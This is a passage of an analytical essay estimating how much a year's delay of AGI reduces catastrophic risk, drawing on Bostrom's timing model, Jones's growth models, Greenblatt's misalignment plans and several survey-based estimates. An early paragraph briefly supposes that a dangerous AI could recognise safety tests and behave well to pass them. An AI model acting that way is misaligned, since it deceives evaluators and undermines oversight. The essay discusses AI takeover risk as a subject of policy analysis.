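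At the assumed rates, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk has fallen to 40%. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. The decision-maker then launches or carries on, depending on the results so far.

Testing can make the average launch earlier or later. In a scenario with five years before AGI exists, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, apparently because systems that look safe can launch sooner. Expected value rises by 2–3% in both scenarios.

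These tests are crude, but a dangerous system can't recognise them and behave well to pass, as it might with a real test. If it could, a pass would be weaker evidence of safety, and the early launches would be riskier than the model suggests.

### Testing the assumptions

The table starts from the earlier model's 8-month wait, for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and changes one assumption at a time to show which ones matter. The 11-year figure for sacrificing life expectancy comes from a reader who re-ran the model, and the other figures follow from the formulas above.

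| Change to the model | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Successful AI gives endless lives instead of 1,400 years | 5 months |
| Successful AI adds only 20 years to each life | 11 years |
| People die at the actual current rate | About 10 years |
| People give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |
| Only human extinction matters, with a 0.2% background hazard | 23 years |

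Some readers thought that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would make almost any risk worth taking. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary but replied that the fuller models, with discounting and risk aversion, don't lead to an immediate launch in all but extreme cases, even if lives last a billion years. Raising the figure hardly matters here, but the results would change if lives were much shorter or if only some people got the longer lives. If one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, the 97% threshold in the first model would fall to 77%.

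The death rate causes a bigger problem. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is about 63 million, or 0.8% of the population, because most people are young and will live for decades more. Using the actual rate, with some allowance for people growing older, extends the optimal wait from eight months to about ten years. The correction is smaller when the model includes discounting and better lives after launch, where "launch now" becomes a wait of a little over two years. Bostrom's shortest delays are therefore too short, even for someone who accepts the paper's values.

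Those values drew the strongest objections. The researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for ageing parents a shorter one, so the two might roughly cancel. He added that concern about the world ending belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which the paper left for future work.

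Another critic argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Bostrom replied that governments in practice act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. The critic accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

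The re-run model supports the critic. In the standard case, the best date for existing people gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years would reduce that to 1,008 years but cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Waiting a little over three years would reduce their life expectancy by only 1% and lower the risk to 14%. The recommended eight-month wait adds less than one year to their life expectancy compared with launching immediately. Because many dates are almost equally good for existing people, even a slight preference for humanity's survival should settle the choice between them.

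Several readers also complained that the paper offers no way to live longer other than through AGI. It calculates the effect of a medical breakthrough without AGI but doesn't estimate how likely one is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them) would be a good reason to wait longer. But longevity medicine has advanced slowly, and few people want cryonics. AI short of AGI might speed up medicine, which Bostrom counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

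The results depend just as heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody has measured. If the risk is 20%, the best choice is to launch immediately when safety progress is 1% a year, and to wait 2.6 years when it is 50% a year. The burst of progress once AGI exists is plausible, but Bostrom chose the 70% figure to illustrate the idea.

Finally, the models assume that one decision-maker chooses the date for everyone, but real people would choose different dates. On Bostrom's formula, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live would launch at any risk below 48%, while someone with sixty years left would wait until it fell to 13%. Under the simplest rule, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk fell to 2%. Publishing a safety method could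 then do harm if it lowered the risk enough for that government to launch before anyone could persuade it to wait.

A single decision-maker might also never launch. According to Bostrom, the danger is psychological, because people fear an immediate risk much more than a distant one and might postpone the launch each time the date came round. The model itself would not produce the same three-year delay every time someone ran it, as one reader worried it would, because the risk keeps falling towards a fixed p*.

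### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied the related question of how much danger is worth accepting for higher living standards. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models an AI that makes the economy grow very fast but has the same chance of killing everyone each year it runs. A planner decides when to switch it off. SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* gives the main example, in which the yearly risk is 1% and the planner runs AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption.

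A short calculation reproduces these numbers. Suppose being alive at today's level of consumption is worth 6 units a year, and this value grows with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption growth of 10% a year then adds 0.1 units annually, while a 1% annual chance of extinction means an expected loss of 1% of the value of being alive. That loss is 0.06 units at first, so running AI is worthwhile. It reaches 0.1 units when being alive is worth 10 units a year, which requires a 55-fold rise in consumption and takes 40 years. The chance that humanity survives those 40 years is 67%.

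If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss from it would be 0.12 units from the start, and the planner would never switch AI on. The result is just as sensitive to how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. With a relative risk aversion of 2, instead of the 1 that logarithmic utility implies, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction, because extra consumption soon matters little to people who are already well off, and they have more to lose. Bostrom notes that the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

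Delay has no safety benefit in Jones's basic model, because the yearly risk is the same whenever AI starts running. Starting a year later only postpones the growth and the danger. Safety research that halved the yearly risk would even raise the total chance of extinction from 33% to 50%, because the planner with logarithmic utility would run AI for 140 years instead of 40. Consumption would have grown more than a million-fold by the end of those 140 years, so this result may reflect the limits of logarithmic utility more than the effects of safety research.

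Houlden's essay, also called *The AI Dilemma* (2024), extended the model so that pausing makes AI safer. An August 2025 update corrected a programming error in the table of optimal pauses. The original code had selected the best of the nearby options and missed better ones further away. In the corrected table, pausing is worthwhile in some cases after all.

### When faster growth makes the world safer

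Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose the world has to spend 50 years at dangerous levels of technology, with a risk of 0.2% a year, before it reaches safe ones. Its chance of surviving that period is about 90%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 95%. If no level of technology is safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't reduce the chance of long-term survival. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level also makes catastrophe certain eventually, as it does under the simplest timing rule.

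Their second model gives a reason to expect that safe levels exist. Society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger from new technology. In one version, the risk is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. When technology doubles, people can halve that share, consume as much as before and face half the risk. As they get richer, they care more about safety than about extra consumption, so they spend more on it. The yearly risk may rise at first and then fall, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

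This is a much stronger argument against slowing all technology than against delaying AI alone. The basic result covers only an acceleration that brings all technologies forward together, including those that reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve as time passes, regardless of how fast dangerous technology advances. In that case, speeding up the technology can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. The second model avoids this because the planner increases safety spending as technology advances. Whether AI fits that model depends on whether safety effort grows with AI's capabilities or with the passage of time, and the evidence is mixed.

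They also consider transition risk and find that acceleration can either raise or lower it. If building superintelligence carries a fixed, one-time risk of catastrophe, building it in 2028 is as risky as building it in 2029. Delay reduces this risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

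## Published estimates and what they imply

When people put a figure on a year's delay, they may mean the risk it removes, the risk they would accept to avoid it, or the money it would be worth. Mixing these up causes large errors. Someone who says they would accept at most 0.1 percentage points of risk to avoid a year's delay may well think the delay would remove two percentage points.

### The risk a year removes

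The highest published figure comes indirectly from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which describes five levels of political will. Under Plan A, countries cooperate and spend about ten years on safety. Under Plan B, the American government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care, and under Plan E almost nobody tries. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

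Dividing the difference by ten years gives 6.8 points a year. But the plans differ in effort as well as time, and a careless company with ten more years might achieve very little, so 6.8 is better read as an upper limit. The table compares it with figures from earlier sections.

| Estimate | Points per extra year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Plan E compared with Plan A | Up to 6.8 | Personal judgement |
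| Metaculus, arrival in the late 2020s compared with the 2030s | 2.9 | Forecasts for worlds that differ in other ways |
| Safety field growing 25% a year, five points per doubling | 1.6 | Rough growth data, assumed returns |
| McAleese | 1 | Personal guess |
| Metaculus, the 2030s compared with 2040–2059 | 0.8 | Forecasts for worlds that differ in other ways |
| Online comment on stretching four years of preparation to five | 0.2–0.3 | Personal guess |

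At 1.6 points a year, a month is worth about 0.13 points and a day about 0.004. Most of the figures lie between 0.8 and 3 points, but their agreement is weak evidence because none of them comes from measuring how much risk a year of work removed.

### Buying time for everyone else

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez asked in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) whether a safety researcher would do more good by delaying AI than by doing research, but they didn't estimate the value of a year in points. They thought about 20% of alignment researchers were working on delay and that 40–60% should be. Their suggestions included tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, experiments that make abstract worries concrete, and conversations with the people who run AI companies.

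Their main argument is that a delay gives the whole field more time. A reader turned this into a rule. Suppose AI is n years away and p people do safety research. An average researcher who delays AI by m years gives the field m × p years of work, so delay beats a personal career in research when

m × p > n.

The break-even delay is 12 days with 300 researchers and ten years to go, and 16 hours with the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025 and two years to go.

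The break-even delay may be even shorter for a typical researcher. Larsen and colleagues thought the best researchers might be more than 50–100 times as valuable as the median one. If one researcher in twenty is fifty times as productive as the rest, average productivity is about 3.5 times the median, and the median researcher in the first example breaks even with a delay of three and a half days. Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted people with promising research agendas to continue and most others to consider working on delay.

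The rule doesn't account for how hard it is to delay AI by 12 days. Another reader, Linch, pointed out that about 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities and 300 were working on alignment. By that count, someone would have to be about a hundred times better at delaying AI than at safety research. A third reader thought the 30,000 were irrelevant because they make both kinds of work harder. An average member of a group of 300 does 0.3% of its research, so that person only has to delay AI by 0.3% of the time they spend trying.

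Both calculations describe the same task. If AI progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, slowing it by 0.3% means cancelling out the work of about 100 of the 30,000 people in the field. Hardly anyone could do that by persuading researchers one at a time, but someone who helped to pass a law or broker an agreement between companies might. Companies would also resist being slowed down, but they would probably welcome a cheap safety method.

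Persuading one person to move from capabilities to safety enlarges the safety field by 0.3% and shrinks the capabilities field by 0.003%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety work rather than from delaying transformative AI.

Larsen and colleagues valued late years more than early ones and thought it plausible that a year of research with AI assistants would be worth 5–10 times as much as a year in 2022. One critic replied that the phrase "buying time" hides this distinction. If careful companies slow down now, they gain early time but may use up the lead they would need to pause later.

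Larsen personally thought the strongest argument against working on delay was that slowing the most careful companies could let a less careful one build AGI first. The three writers guessed in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few similar developers were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. They accepted some risk of losing that lead because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all.

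### The risk people would accept to avoid waiting

In a 2025 online exchange, one participant was willing to accept about 0.1 points of existential risk to avoid each year of delay. Another called this very aggressive, doubted that any government would knowingly choose it, and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01 points.

The first participant and the critic were estimating different things. The first participant assumed the United States was already delaying AI for many years to make it safe. In that scenario, each further year carried perhaps a 1% chance of some shock that would put AI development under worse management. If such a shock raised the risk by ten percentage points, waiting a year would add 0.1 points of risk from shocks alone. The critic agreed that the figure made sense on that basis. Leaving shocks aside, the first participant would accept only about 0.002 points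 of added risk to get the benefits of AI a year sooner, which is less than the critic's guess at what society would accept.

The 0.1 is therefore mostly an estimate of how much danger waiting adds, rather than of impatience. It applies only to a world with good policies. If companies are racing, a shock might help.

The first participant also suspected that how people judge a delay depends on what they regard as normal. A government might refuse to speed AI up by a year if that added 0.1 points of risk, but also refuse to slow it down by a year to remove 0.1 points. Governments already tolerate nuclear risks that they could apparently reduce at some cost.

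Another discussion produced a wider range of thresholds. One participant thought that people who care mainly about the long-term future should keep waiting until a further year removes only 0.01–0.1 points. The participant thought the threshold might be about three times as high for ordinary people, on the view that they care more about avoiding the collapse of society than about life extension. The threshold was about one point for someone who counts only existing people and thinks that extra wealth and extra centuries of life soon lose their value.

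These thresholds refer to the reduction in risk from one more year, not to total risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the yearly reduction falls to 0.1 percentage points when the remaining risk is 1%. Starting from 30%, that takes about 32 years. With a threshold of one percentage point, the wait is about ten years.

The other participant found very long delays intolerable and objected to treating an AI takeover as a total loss. But even the defender of long waits guessed that a future run by such AIs would be 10–30% as valuable as one run by people. Counting that value raises the acceptable risk of takeover by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4, so it can't explain why thresholds differ a hundredfold. Bostrom similarly accounts for the possibility that a takeover might not kill everyone.

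### What a day would be worth in money

One attempt to put a dollar value on delaying AI by a day starts with an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $300 million of extra funding would save about 30,000 lives. That is $10,000 per life, or roughly $0.50 per day of life. If AI has a 10% chance of killing ten billion people, postponing it by one day adds an average of one billion days of life, worth about $500 million.

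This estimate counts only the extra day that people live before the catastrophe. It assumes that nobody uses the day to make AI safer, and it leaves out what people lose by waiting if AI would have gone well. If an extra year lowers extinction risk by 1.6 percentage points, one extra day prevents about 360,000 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive, which is worth $3.6 billion at GiveWell's price per death prevented.

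A commenter objected that $0.50 is what charities pay to extend a life by a day, not what the day is worth. People in rich countries often spend thousands of dollars for an extra day of life. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, a thousand times GiveWell's cost of saving one. At that value, a day's delay is worth about $440 to each American, or nearly two days of economic output per person.

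The same commenter noted that no existing project can take $500 million and reliably postpone AI by a day. Some efforts might do so for much less, but someone would have to set them up, and they may take years to develop.

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, prices safety spending instead of time. Part of the risk is beyond anyone's reach, and spending removes the rest at a diminishing rate. If the initial risk is δ₀, the removable share is φ, and one year's entire GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ of the removable part, then spending G years' worth of GDP leaves a risk of

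δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^G].

Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk, with the danger arriving in ten years. Half of the risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that a society concerned only with its present members should spend 15.8% of GDP a year. In ten million simulations with varied inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

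Spending 15.8% of GDP is inconsistent with the draft paper's own value of life. Over ten years, that spending comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The draft seems to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which would make the benefit ten times too large.

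With matching units, the formula gives optimal spending of zero for a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The formula therefore still supports very large spending for people who believe the survey, but not for those who think the risk is 1%.

In this model, an extra year reduces risk only if someone spends money on safety work during that year. If the risk is 10% and 15.8% of GDP goes to safety, the first year reduces the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, and the eleventh would reduce it by 0.17.

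### A combined estimate

A transparent estimate can be built from five inputs:

value of a year = starting risk × rate of safety progress × timing × share of the gain kept − harm from the delay.

The starting risk has the most support, though all of it is opinion. The low value, 5%, is the lower median in the survey. The high value, 50%, matches the Metaculus figure for AGI before 2030 and Christiano's estimate for a world where developers move as fast as they can. The middle value, 25%, is a little below the Metaculus figure for AGI in the 2030s.

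The three rates of safety progress, 1%, 5% and 20%, are assumptions. McAleese guesses that risk falls by one percentage point a year from 50%, which implies a rate of 2%. Bostrom assumes 5% or 10% before AGI exists.

The estimate adjusts for timing by halving the value of an early year and doubling that of a late one, so a late year is worth four times as much as an early one. Christiano guessed a ratio of about two. At the rates Bostrom assumes, the first year after AGI exists removes 43% of the remaining risk, four to nine times as much as an earlier year. There are good arguments that late years are worth more, but the size of the difference is a guess.

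The last two inputs describe how well people carry out the delay. A well-executed delay keeps the whole gain, an ordinary one keeps half because developers later make up some of the time, and a poorly executed one keeps a quarter. A poorly executed delay also adds one point of risk, as it would if, for example, it had a one-in-five chance of passing the lead to a developer whose system was five points more dangerous.

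Multiplying the middle values gives 25% × 5% × 1 × ½, or about 0.6 percentage points. The last column shows how much the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Low, middle, high | Status | Result, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 5%, 25%, 50% | Evidence of opinion | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| Rate of safety progress | 1%, 5%, 20% | Assumption | 0.1 to 2.5 |
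| Timing | ×0.5, ×1, ×2 | Assumption | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Share of the gain kept | 25%, 50%, 100% | Assumption | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Harm from the delay | 1 point, none, none | Assumption | −0.4 to 0.6 |

The rate of safety progress affects the result most, especially over a long delay such as the ten years recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Ten full years of safety work would reduce a 25% risk to 22.6% at a rate of 1% a year, to 15% at 5%, and to 2.7% at 20%.

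Only the harm from the delay can make the result negative. The next table keeps the starting risk at 25% and the rate at 5%, and varies the timing and quality of the delay together.

| | Badly made | Ordinary | Well made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Timing unknown | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Late year | −0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The starting risk and the rate of progress probably aren't independent, because a harder alignment problem means both more risk and slower progress. The nine combinations of the two inputs average 2.3 points before the adjustments for timing and quality. The average falls to 0.9 if high risk always goes with slow progress and low risk with fast progress. Multiplying a pessimist's risk by an optimist's rate gives ten points a year, an estimate that few pessimists or optimists would give.

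An ordinary one-year delay lowers risk by 0.6 points, which easily meets the thresholds of people who care mainly about the long-term future. It falls short of the 0.8 points needed to make up for a year of deaths if AI gave everyone now alive a very long life. A late, well-executed delay meets both thresholds, as well as the roughly 1.8 points that Bostrom's life-expectancy formula requires at this level of risk. A badly executed delay meets none of these thresholds because it raises risk.
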